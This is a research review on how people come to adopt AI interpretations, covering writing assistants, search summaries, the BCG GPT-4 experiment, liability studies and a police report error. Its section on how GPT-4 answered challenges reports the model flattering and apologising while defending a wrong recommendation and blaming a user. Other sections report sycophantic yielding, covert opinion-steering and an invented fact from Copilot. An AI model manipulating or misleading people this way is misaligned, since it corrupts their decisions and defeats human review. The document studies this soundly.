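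It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to AI, because no group received the same suggestion from a person. Someone who has just been wrong might cling to a stranger's answer as readily as to a machine's.

Following advice after a failure may also be rational. Under the formula for the best weight on advice, a judge who learns that her errors are larger than she thought should give the advice more weight. A participant who had just got a puzzle wrong could reasonably suspect that an AI with 70% accuracy would do better, and some students did weigh their confidence against that figure. This could explain the higher acceptance rate without invoking frames. It explains less well why people stopped looking for other solutions, since looking would have taken little effort.

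Di Prisco and Dello Russo warn that the events that break people's frames tend to be rare, so AI systems may have few examples of them and may err just when people rely on them most. This worry is reasonable for a system that has learned only from one company's delivery records, but less convincing for a language model, since a crisis that is new to this buyer may have happened to hundreds of other companies. The experiments don't settle the question, because the researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

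### Answers that arrive before a view has formed

If the buyer asks a chatbot on the morning of the third missed delivery, she may not have an explanation yet. In *Who's Sense is This?*, Cheng and Houben (2026) argue that AI can most easily narrow an inquiry at this stage. People's understanding of a complicated situation starts out vague, and an AI tends to turn it into a clear statement, sometimes adding hypotheses that nobody in the group had suggested. Earlier research on collaboration found that when someone shares an insight too soon, the group can converge on it before anyone has checked its quality. Cheng and Houben expect the same with AI, for example when investigators ask it to connect clues in an incomplete criminal case. Their paper is a short workshop paper without data.

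Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2026), in *How Much Can AI Understand?*, add that the risk should grow with the amount of interpretive work the AI does. A summary that keeps only the "important" points of a discussion saves readers more time than one that lightly condenses it, but readers have to trust the system's judgment more. Such a summary can also drop minority opinions and make a group appear to agree when it doesn't. If the pump company's AI meeting notes record that purchasing and finance "agreed the supplier is in distress", finance's doubts may not come up again until the foundry has received an advance payment. Cho and colleagues base their model on studies of how Wikipedia editors read discussions, but they haven't tested this prediction.

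Writing assistants offer a partial test, because they suggest ideas while people are still working out what to write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people were asked to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant, built on the early language model GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

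Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell published a follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026 that covered topics including the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes moved toward the assistant's position by almost half a point on a five-point scale, Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports. About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested text, yet their attitudes shifted too, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Suggestions shown during writing had more effect than a fixed list of arguments.

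In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and reanalyzed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often while the writer was still thinking. Many interviewees then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out their own view. Agreement was an easy standard to meet, and one person who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

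The reanalysis fits these accounts. Participants with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without AI did. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions, 14.5% of the finished posts and 7.5% of the text that people wrote themselves. Across all topics, participants who saw at least one suggestion about a topic had about four times the odds of covering it, and 1.65 times the odds of covering it in their own words. These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence because it completes text that someone has already begun. A person who starts writing about loneliness will therefore see more suggestions about loneliness.

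Writers felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One denied any influence, saying "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". But people could choose only among the ideas that appeared. The buyer would be in a similar position if she wrote her report on the foundry in a program that completes her sentences. She could delete "cash-flow problems" and write her own paragraph, but it might still be about cash.

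The effect on inquiry was mixed. Another interviewee would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant. Yet as a group, people writing with AI covered a narrower range of topics than people writing alone. Ten buyers using the same assistant could each gain an idea and still have fewer ideas among them than if they had worked without it. The experiments did not compare early suggestions with later ones, so they don't show whether timing matters. The assistants were also designed to argue for one side, so an ordinary assistant might have less effect.

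### Summaries that add nothing new

An AI summary can change people's minds even when it contains only information they could have read elsewhere on the page. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified foods. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that drew on these results but mentioned only the benefits or only the harms.

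People who saw a summary along with the results had attitudes about 0.4 points closer to its position, on a six-point scale, than people who saw the results alone. Xu and colleagues conclude that summaries also affected people's intentions and policy support. But in separate comparisons, summaries of harms affected all three measures, while summaries of benefits clearly affected only attitudes. Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle had an additional effect on attitudes, but this was clear only for harms.

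People who knew less about a topic were more easily moved by summaries of benefits, but not by summaries of harms. People who trusted AI more were generally easier to persuade. The researchers asked about familiarity and trust only after showing the page, so the summary could have affected those answers. Participants also couldn't click on any result, and they answered immediately. Someone making a real decision might read further or read only the summary.

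Emphasis can also influence people in conversation. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people discuss US defense spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same budget facts, but one also appealed to values that favored lower spending, and another to values that favored higher spending. People who talked to either of these two moved toward the spending level it favored. However, a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favored cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favored increases, often by hardening their original position. This fits the idea that people with a working frame reject what conflicts with it. The evidence is tentative because it comes partly from the researchers' reading of the conversations, and 178 of the 514 people they recruited didn't finish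 or didn't qualify.

People also adopt an AI's reading of ambiguous material when nothing else has cast doubt on their own. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed. The influence can also continue after the advice stops. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reported that people who had classified simulated medical images with help from a biased AI went on to make the same kind of errors without it.

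Telling people about the bias may not help. In the *Science Advances* study, neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards removed the effect, according to The Transmitter. But in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT was less persuasive on economic policy after people had read that its training data favored the opposing party. One possible reason for the difference is that people given a partisan warning know which way to correct and can see the claims in a conversation, while someone finishing a sentence may not notice a claim to resist.

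### Conditions for adoption

The table separates conditions that researchers varied in an experiment, conditions they only measured alongside adoption, and conditions that remain theory. Most participants were laypeople or students. Professionals may not be much more cautious. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that Choi and colleagues (2024) found that experts accepted language models' suggestions without much revision.

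| People are more likely to adopt the AI's reading when | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Their own explanation has just failed | Tested by experiment | Di Prisco and Dello Russo, on number puzzles only |
| The AI's answer fits the pattern they expect | Tested by experiment | Di Prisco and Dello Russo; clear against the valid answer that broke the pattern, not against the meaningless one |
| The AI presents only one side | Tested by experiment | Jakesch and colleagues on writing, Xu and colleagues on summaries |
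| They trust AI in general | Tested as a correlation | Xu and colleagues, for most outcomes |
| They know little about the subject | Tested as a correlation, with mixed results | Xu and colleagues, for summaries of benefits |
| The answer arrives before they have a view | Theorized | Cheng and Houben; the interviews by Bhat and colleagues fit |
| The AI does more of the interpretive work | Theorized | Cho and colleagues |
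| They feel free to change the answer later | Theorized | Bhat and colleagues, from interviews |

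## What happens when people question the AI

The usual safeguard against bad AI advice is human review, in which someone reads the output, questions anything doubtful and then decides. Review can catch errors only if people question the AI when it is wrong, and if wrong answers hold up less well under questioning than right ones. Neither condition is safe to assume, although some of the best-known evidence on this comes from a model that is now old.

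### Consultants and a case that misled GPT-4

In May and June 2023, 758 junior consultants at Boston Consulting Group took part in an experiment with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that spring. Academics from several universities helped design the experiment and analyzed the data. About half (373) worked on a case about Kleding, a fictitious clothing company with men's, women's and children's brands. These consultants read interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial results, then told the chief executive which brand to invest in to increase revenue. One group worked without AI, a second had access to GPT-4, and a third had access to GPT-4 after 30 minutes of training. Completing the experiment counted toward annual bonuses, and managers learned who the top performers were.

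The designers made the case hard enough that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. According to BCG, 85% of the consultants working alone chose the right brand, and those with GPT-4 did 23% worse, which implies that about 65% of them chose correctly. Both groups had the interviews and the figures, and most people could interpret them correctly without help. Researchers call it automation bias when people follow a machine's output even though other available evidence contradicts it.

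The trained consultants did considerably worse than the untrained ones who had GPT-4, even though the training included an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and a warning not to rely on it heavily for this kind of problem. BCG's guess is that the training made them overconfident. Even the consultants who had done best on a similar case without AI performed 17% worse with it. Many participants said afterwards that they had found GPT-4's reasons very convincing.

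The other consultants developed ideas for a new shoe, and GPT-4 raised the quality of their work by 40%. Those who changed its draft the most tended to get the lowest grades. The consultants would therefore have done best to copy the model on the shoe task and distrust it on the Kleding case, even though its prose was fluent on both. Deciding why a supplier is late is more like the Kleding case, since it means weighing interviews against figures. But the buyer at the pump company has no list of possible answers, whereas the consultants could choose from three brands.

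### How GPT-4 answered challenges

A follow-up study examined how GPT-4 replied to the consultants who questioned its recommendation. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes how the replies escalated in three stages. GPT-4 first added statistics and other information that supported its original conclusion. When consultants pushed further, it apologized, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the conclusion. If they continued, it combined a wider range of appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. In one reply, it apologized for the confusion and then blamed the consultant for not providing any financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model produced large amounts of unrequested data and analysis.

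This differs from the sycophancy that other studies measure, because GPT-4 agreed with the consultants in tone without changing its recommendation. Someone who reads "You are correct in your assessment" may well think the model has taken her objection into account. If the buyer points out that a foundry short of cash would be unlikely to pay a penalty without complaint, a chatbot could praise the observation, add three paragraphs on foundry finances, and still conclude that the supplier is short of cash.

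Accounts of the follow-up give different numbers of participants. Walsh describes 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output, while *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) refers to a study involving 244. The larger number is probably everyone who had GPT-4 for the Kleding case. MIT Sloan reports that 244 consultants had the model for a case about three brands, and 244 is about two thirds of the 373 participants, which fits with two of the three groups having it. The 72 are then probably those who challenged its answer. If so, about 70% of the people with access to a misleading model never seriously questioned it, which may matter more than how it replied to the rest.

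Walsh also gives a total of 4,339 prompts. If the 72 wrote all of them, they averaged 60 each in a session of at most an hour. It seems more realistic that all 244 wrote them, averaging 18 each.

The follow-up is better evidence of how the model replied than of how its replies affected the consultants. Walsh doesn't report how often the consultants who challenged GPT-4 ended up with the wrong brand, or whether they did worse than those who never challenged it. They may well have done better. Some of the escalation could also be due to length, since persistent questioning makes a conversation longer and leaves room for more kinds of appeal.

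Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education technology, raises two further objections. First, he doubts that the case has a correct answer, and if it has none, GPT-4 was only defending a reasonable position. The 85% success rate among consultants working alone makes this less likely, although people trained at one firm may read such cases the same way. Second, he argues that a model told to validate its answer will defend it, as people do when told the same thing. This seems right. "Why this brand?" is a request for reasons in favor, so a consultant who wants to find an error might learn more by asking which interviews count against the recommendation or, as the researchers advise, by checking the figures outside the chat.

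### What a change of answer is worth

GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and today's models are far more capable, so its habit of defending its answers is weak evidence of how a 2026 model responds to a challenge. Some models have the opposite fault of giving in too easily. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) gives examples of conversations in which arguments for misinformation led GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to abandon correct answers. When the researchers asked the original question again without the arguments, they confirmed that the model's answer had changed. The examples were selected, so they show that this happens but not how often.

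The experiments by Nogueira and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues found that newer models also change their answers when users question them, some far more than others. Neither experiment shows whether a model that does this is correcting a mistake or giving in.

A reviewer needs to know how often the model retracts wrong answers compared with right ones. Let q be the chance that an answer is wrong before anyone questions it, w the share of wrong answers that the model retracts under questioning, and c the share of correct answers that it retracts. If the model retracts its answer, the odds that the answer was wrong become:

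odds of error after a retraction = [q / (1 − q)] × (w / c)

Suppose a chatbot's readings are wrong 30% of the time, and when a buyer objects, it retracts 60% of the wrong ones and 40% of the right ones. If it retracts a reading, the chance that the reading was wrong rises only to 39%, so it is still more likely right than wrong. If the chatbot stands by the reading, that chance falls to 22%. The buyer therefore learns only a little about whether a reading is right by questioning it. She learns nothing if the chatbot retracts right and wrong readings at the same rate, or never retracts any.

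Researchers can estimate w and c on exam questions by challenging a model on answers they already know. Nobody can do this directly for a question like what three late deliveries mean. The buyer's tone also affects the result, because a model that yields to confident users will retract more correct answers when she sounds sure. She can, however, look at the reason the model gives for changing its answer. A retraction that cites a delivery date she can find in the emails deserves more weight than one that only tells her she raised an excellent point.

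### Radiologists who could not ask for reasons

Unlike the consultants, who could ask GPT-4 for as many reasons as they liked, the radiologists in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) used AI tools that gave results without explaining them. The study followed three departments at a major US hospital, which used AI to help diagnose lung cancer, diagnose breast cancer and assess the age of children's bones. In all three, the AI often disagreed with the radiologist's initial judgment. This made radiologists less certain, since they couldn't tell whether the tool had detected something they had missed or had made a mistake.

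Only the lung radiologists regularly worked the AI's results into their final judgments. They used what Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices", which are ways of relating the tool's claim to their own and reconciling the two when they conflict. Radiologists in the other two departments either ignored the AI's input or accepted it without much reflection, and in both cases they didn't compare its judgment with their own.

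Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the difference between departments to these practices, which took considerable effort from people who were already overstretched. The kind of output may also have mattered, because a bone-age tool produces a single number with little to examine, while a radiologist can look for a suspected tumor again in the scan. The study was observational and covered one hospital, where the departments differed in their tools, images and diseases, so it can't show that the breast radiologists would have used AI well if they had copied their colleagues' methods.

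The lung radiologists interrogated the AI differently from the consultants. A radiologist formed her own view before considering the AI's, then tested any disagreement against what she knew of the case. A consultant who asked GPT-4 to justify its answer got more text from the source she was trying to check. The buyer could follow the radiologists' method by rereading the emails or calling the foundry's other customers. Both take longer than typing another question, and a department that expects AI to save time may not allow for that.

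### How often people accept wrong answers

In the hospital and the consulting firm, it is hard to tell whether people accepted the AI's answer carelessly or struggled with the task. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used simpler problems to measure how closely people's accuracy follows an AI's. In three experiments with a total of 9,593 trials, 1,372 people answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

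Some participants worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give each person who could consult it right answers to some questions and wrong answers to others. People consulted it on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, when the chatbot was right, people with access to it were 25 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and when it was wrong, they were 15 points less accurate. Using it also made people more confident, even when they had made mistakes.

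Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, as when someone uses a calculator for one step of a problem but still does the reasoning. Their term is close to deference, but the accuracy figures don't measure how closely participants scrutinized the output. Participants followed the chatbot more if they trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). This pattern is consistent with low scrutiny but doesn't prove it.

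Constantin (2026) reports in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* that people accepted the AI's wrong answers 80% of the time. Accuracy dropped by only 15 points, but that figure covers all trials, whereas the 80% probably counts only those on which people consulted the chatbot. Many people would also have got these questions wrong by themselves, so accepting a wrong answer often made no difference to their accuracy.

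The same figures show why following the chatbot could still raise accuracy. If it is right with probability a, and the gain and loss stay the same whatever a is, the average change in accuracy is 25a − 15(1 − a) points, which is positive whenever a is above 0.375. So people who surrendered to a chatbot that was right only half the time would still have scored better on average than people working alone. They would have done better still if they had rejected its wrong answers, but most of them seem to have lacked that ability, which review depends on.

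In the third experiment, participants earned money for each correct answer and learned after each question whether they had been right. Shaw and Nave report that a faulty chatbot still lowered accuracy, though payment and feedback may have weakened the effect. Because the experiment introduced both together, it can't show what either does by itself. The chatbot's effect also persisted in the second experiment, which added time pressure.

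This can be reconciled with the experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which feedback sharply reduced the influence of a model that had always been wrong. Their students could simply learn to stop trusting the model. When a chatbot is right on some questions and wrong on others, people learn only that it makes mistakes, and they still have to work out which answers are wrong. A buyer may know from experience that her chatbot is sometimes wrong about suppliers and still have no idea whether it is wrong about a particular one.

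The three experiments show that people often miss errors in short puzzles that a minute of arithmetic would reveal, and they would probably not catch more of them in a long account of a supplier's finances. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the work to managers with the broader claim that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but three experiments on short puzzles can't establish that.

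### Whether explanations expose errors

Explanations should help if people accept wrong answers because they can't see the reasoning, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The hospital study suggests that they would help, since the lack of reasons left radiologists unsure what to do about a disagreement. The evidence for the second effect is fairly strong. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, a model changed far more minds by arguing for a wrong answer in conversation than by just naming it.

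In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave participants a ten-question quiz of trivia and short-term forecasts, with bonuses for the most accurate. Some participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for at least two minutes about each question. The researchers had told the model to argue for the correct answer on some questions and for the incorrect one on others. These participants knew that their partner's input might not be helpful, and they could question it. They still did worse than people working alone when the model argued for incorrect answers, though they did better when it argued for correct ones.

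That model was instructed to persuade. An ordinary chatbot is not, but it can still write a good case for a bad answer. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) classified the persuasive techniques in explanations that three models wrote for answers including the second-best option on commonsense questions. Appeals to logic were the most common, followed by appeals to evidence, while appeals to experts or to popular opinion were rare. A careful reviewer looks for logic and evidence in a sound explanation, and one who has learned to distrust flattery and name-dropping would find little of either in these.

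A lot of supporting detail isn't a reliable sign of quality either. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Rand, 2025) summarizes a study in which training methods raised a model's persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting methods by as much as 27%. The methods worked by making better use of the model's ability to retrieve information quickly and use it strategically. Where they made the model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate. The result concerns politics and models tuned to persuade, but it gives a reason to be wary of the first stage of GPT-4's response to the consultants, when it answered a challenge with more statistics.

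A message's persuasiveness depends on its structure and style as well as its content, according to the review of earlier research in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Two explanations of the late castings could therefore cite the same emails but convince different numbers of buyers. A narrative in which the foundry loses a customer, runs short of cash and stops returning calls might convince more people than a list of the same facts, because it has the coherence people look for in a plausible account.

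Explanations probably help most when checking them is easier than solving the problem. Anyone told that the ball costs 5 cents because the bat then costs $1.05 can confirm it in a few seconds, even if they would never have found the answer themselves. In the Kleding case, a consultant could compare a sales figure in GPT-4's answer with the spreadsheet, but she could not check in the same way whether the model had given one executive's complaint too much weight.

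Explanations of ambiguous situations combine claims that are easy to check with interpretations that are not. For example, an AI might tell a buyer that a foundry missed its deadlines on the 3rd, the 10th and the 17th, and that this pattern suggests financial distress. The buyer may verify every date and become more confident in the conclusion, even though a broken furnace would explain the delays equally well.

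## How rank, liability and workflow turn reliance into practice

Once the buyer at the pump company accepts the chatbot's explanation, other people begin to act on it. Whether the whole company comes to rely on AI in this way depends on factors outside the chat, such as how much her superiors trust AI, who gets blamed when someone ignores its advice and is wrong, and what happens to her report after she sends it.

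### What executives say about their own trust

In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI in their jobs. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of the 503 executives and 34.8% of the 1,547 managers said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of the 2,952 employees who manage nobody. The gap between either group and everyone else is too large to be chance, though the difference between executives and managers could easily be. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that executives were also more than twice as likely as ordinary employees to trust AI over a knowledgeable colleague.

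The survey recorded how people describe themselves and, as Peck notes, did not measure whether executives follow AI's advice in consequential decisions. What people report can differ from what they do, as it did in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues. The question was also broad enough that a vice president might have had in mind a point of tax law or the meaning of a competitor's price cut, and trusting AI over oneself is more sensible about the tax question than about the price cut. The survey covered only people who use AI at work, so it doesn't show what executives in general think.

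Other surveys point in the same direction but report different percentages. Batchelder cites 2025 research by the software company SAP in which 74% of executives trusted AI more than colleagues or friends for business advice. Futurism describes a poll of 200 British business leaders, 46% of whom said they relied on AI's advice more than on their colleagues'. Because the figure ranges from a third to three quarters depending on who asks and how, the exact percentages deserve little weight. The difference between ranks within the Charter survey is more informative because everyone there answered the same questions.

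Two of Charter's other questions come closer to measuring behavior. Among executives, 81% said they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers. Yet executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output they doubted. Someone could check an answer, remain unsure and use it anyway. Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, told Batchelder that executives probably worry less about losing their jobs over a mistake. His explanation is a guess, but it suggests that executives' checks may not keep much doubtful output from being used.

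An executive's trust in AI affects more people than a junior employee's, because executives decide what others have to answer for. Elliott describes a chief financial officer who puts the marketing chief's campaign into ChatGPT and quizzes her on it. At the pump company, the finance director might paste the buyer's report into a chatbot and ask the buyer why she ruled out bankruptcy. She then has to answer the chatbot's objections, good or bad. Before her next report, she will probably consult the same chatbot to avoid being caught out. If her colleagues do the same, the whole department will be preparing its work around the AI's readings without being told to. The survey doesn't measure this effect, and Elliott's example is only an anecdote, but ordinary caution on the buyer's part is enough to start it.

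### Who gets the blame for a miss

People go along with the AI partly out of caution toward their superiors and partly out of fear of blame. The most direct evidence on blame comes from medicine, in an experiment published in 2025. The 1,334 participants, all US adults, read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, reports that 72.9% held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed if an AI had flagged it, compared with 50.0% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

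A 2026 follow-up tested whether a radiologist can reduce this penalty. In the case described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the AI correctly flagged a patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded that there was no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it once without the AI and again with it. The study's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 mock jurors (75%) sided against the radiologist after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after a double reading. Given the sample sizes, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percentage points.

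The radiologist overruled a correct AI in both versions, so the study compares two ways of overruling it. More than half of the jurors found fault even with the radiologist who read the scan twice. It is also unclear whether she fared better because she took more trouble or because she formed her own view before seeing the AI's.

Overruling the AI is riskier for the person than following it. Suppose an AI flags a scan that a radiologist considers clear, and let p be the chance that the AI is right. If she overrules it after a single reading, and every missed bleed goes to trial, the chance that a given juror would find fault with her is about 0.75p. If she orders another scan, she avoids that risk, and if the flag is false, the patient bears the delay and worry. Following the AI is therefore safer for her whenever p is above zero, even if she is nearly certain that it is wrong. Grayson Baird,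 who co-wrote the study, told Penn State that a mistaken disagreement with AI "will be used against you", and that patients and the health system pay for the extra tests that result.

The calculation assumes that a needless scan has no downside for the radiologist. Neither experiment tested this assumption by asking jurors about a radiologist who had followed a false alarm. The participants also read a short written case, without lawyers or expert witnesses, so real juries might divide differently.

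Jurors become more lenient when they learn how often the AI is wrong. In the 2025 experiment, telling them that half of the AI's alarms were false cut the share who blamed the radiologist for overruling it from 72.9% to 48.8%, according to AZmed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third once participants knew how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, suggests in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that people think AI is more accurate than it is, and so harshly judge anyone who contradicts it.

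The buyer cannot use that defense because she has no error rate to show the chief executive. If she overrules the chatbot and the foundry goes bankrupt, the saved chat will contain a warning she ignored. If she follows it and pays in advance to a foundry that was only bluffing, she can use the same chat to show that she took advice. No experiment has tested whether managers blame buyers as mock jurors blame radiologists, but the buyer leaves much the same record as the radiologist.

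### How a reading loses its label

A colleague who knows that an explanation came from a chatbot can discount it or ask what sources the chatbot used. The colleague loses that option if the explanation is presented as the company's own finding. Something like this happened in a British police report in October 2025. The Birmingham football club Aston Villa was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv on November 6, and West Midlands Police were advising a local safety group on the risks. On October 16, after oral briefings from the force, the group advised that the Israeli club's supporters should get no tickets. After public criticism, the group's chair asked for a written report so that members could reconsider.

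The report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK was against West Ham on November 9, 2023, but no such match took place. The claim appeared as an ordinary sentence with an opponent, a competition and a date. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the home secretary, recounts that one interviewee traced it to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Some of the report's material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, where staff should have validated it, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. The chief constable told inspectors and MPs that the force had not used AI. According to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026), he blamed the error on "one individual doing one Google search",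 but later apologized to MPs and said that it came from Copilot.

The evidence does not establish that the AI error caused the ban, although the headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* presents it as the cause. The group had decided before it received the report, and the briefings it relied on did not mention the West Ham match, the false detail that Copilot supplied. Cooke thinks the report's inaccuracies would already have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation, so the error may have influenced the decision indirectly. But he lists seven other errors in the report, none of which he attributes to AI, and concludes that confirmation bias affected how the force reached and presented its view. The people who used Copilot's false detail were already overstating their case.

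The conditions under which AI text loses its label seem to be common. *Executives Are Twice As Likely As Workers To Trust AI* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 36% of AI users in the Charter survey had hidden their use from a manager, colleague or client, most often because they feared looking incompetent. Workers also tend to edit AI text lightly. In a US survey by the research group Epoch AI, workers said they had used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and had heavily reworked or redone only 5%. Many of those outputs may have been fine as they were, so light editing alone doesn't show carelessness.

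Even people with nothing to hide may leave out the source when they shorten a report. If each person who passes on the buyer's reading mentions the chatbot 80% of the time, there is a 51% chance that it is still mentioned after three hand-offs (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Without the label, one opinion can count twice. Suppose the finance director thinks there is a 25% chance that the foundry is short of cash. The buyer's report raises that estimate to 50%, and a matching report from the operations manager raises it to 75%. If both colleagues got their reading from the same chatbot and the same emails, the second report added no information, and the director should have stayed at 50%. The director can correct for this only by knowing where both reports came from.

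### Who interprets the output

How an organization divides the work partly determines whether anyone notices a problem. For *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*, Anthony (2021) spent two years observing four groups in an investment bank that used software to analyze financial data. In some groups, junior bankers assembled the data and ran the analysis, and only senior bankers interpreted the results. Both ranks routinely took the algorithms in their tools for granted without understanding them. In the other groups, junior bankers also interpreted results, and senior bankers commented on their reasoning and choices. Bankers in these groups were aware of the algorithms and understood how they could affect an analysis.

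All the groups had ways of confirming that an analysis was trustworthy, but Anthony found that bankers could follow them without understanding the calculations. A likely reason is that, in the groups that split the work, the people who knew what had gone into the tool had to leave the interpretation to colleagues who had not seen it. The pump company would have the same problem if an assistant pasted the foundry's emails into a chatbot and the purchasing director read only the answer. The assistant might know that the note about a furnace inspection was missing, but would have no reason to think it mattered. Anthony studied one bank before chatbots existed, and its groups may have differed in other ways. In the longer term, the split also held back the expertise of the junior bankers, who would normally become the next generation of interpreters.

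The Dutch police gave the task of interpretation to specialists, with a different result. *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) follows the introduction of a crime-prediction algorithm over 31 months. Intelligence officers translated its output for police managers. They began as messengers, became interpreters and ended as what the researchers call curators, who replaced the algorithm's predictions with their own judgments. The researchers attribute this change to the algorithm's opacity, since officers who could not find out why it had made a prediction had little to translate. The team's earlier paper, *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, reports that officers meant only to support the police came to steer what the police did.

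In this case the organization seems to have deferred to the officers working with the algorithm. A police manager who believed he was acting on a prediction may have been acting on a colleague's opinion, the reverse of the West Midlands mistake. That was not necessarily a worse basis for a decision, since the officers' knowledge of the area may have been a better guide than the algorithm's predictions. But it would make the results of the patrols a misleading measure of the algorithm.

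Passi and Jackson (2018) found something similar in *Trust in Data Science*, a study of corporate data science projects, where trust in a result depended on negotiation and translation between people as well as on the numbers. Chatbots may change this because they do the translating themselves. The person who explains a crime prediction to a manager has a chance to object to it, but a page of prose about the foundry can go straight to the finance director without anyone having to understand it first.

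### Judges and officials who keep their own counsel

People may not form a habit of following AI advice, even after decades of receiving it. American courts have long used risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or to reoffend, and judges see them before deciding on bail or a sentence. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

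The strongest evidence is a randomized trial of 1,891 cases, in which judges saw a score for some cases and not for others. When judges saw the recommendations, they followed them 70% of the time, but they would have made many of the same decisions anyway. The rates at which judges wrongly released or wrongly restricted people did not differ significantly between the two sets of cases. This shows only that the scores made decisions neither better nor worse overall, and some individual decisions may still have changed in each direction.

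Observational studies suggest somewhat larger effects. A meta-analysis of 22 of them found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with risk assessment. In a court that incarcerates half of its defendants, that would reduce the share to about 39%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the reduction small and note that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. They also cite research by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time, whereas a growing habit of deference would have increased it.

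Judges who ignored the scores did not always make better decisions, however. In a study of 62 judges that the review describes, some who overrode the algorithm did better than it would have, apparently because they paid attention to aggravating circumstances in the case reports. Others did worse, and they tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, a poor predictor of misbehavior before trial. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges' departures from the tool's advice meant longer sentences for Black defendants.

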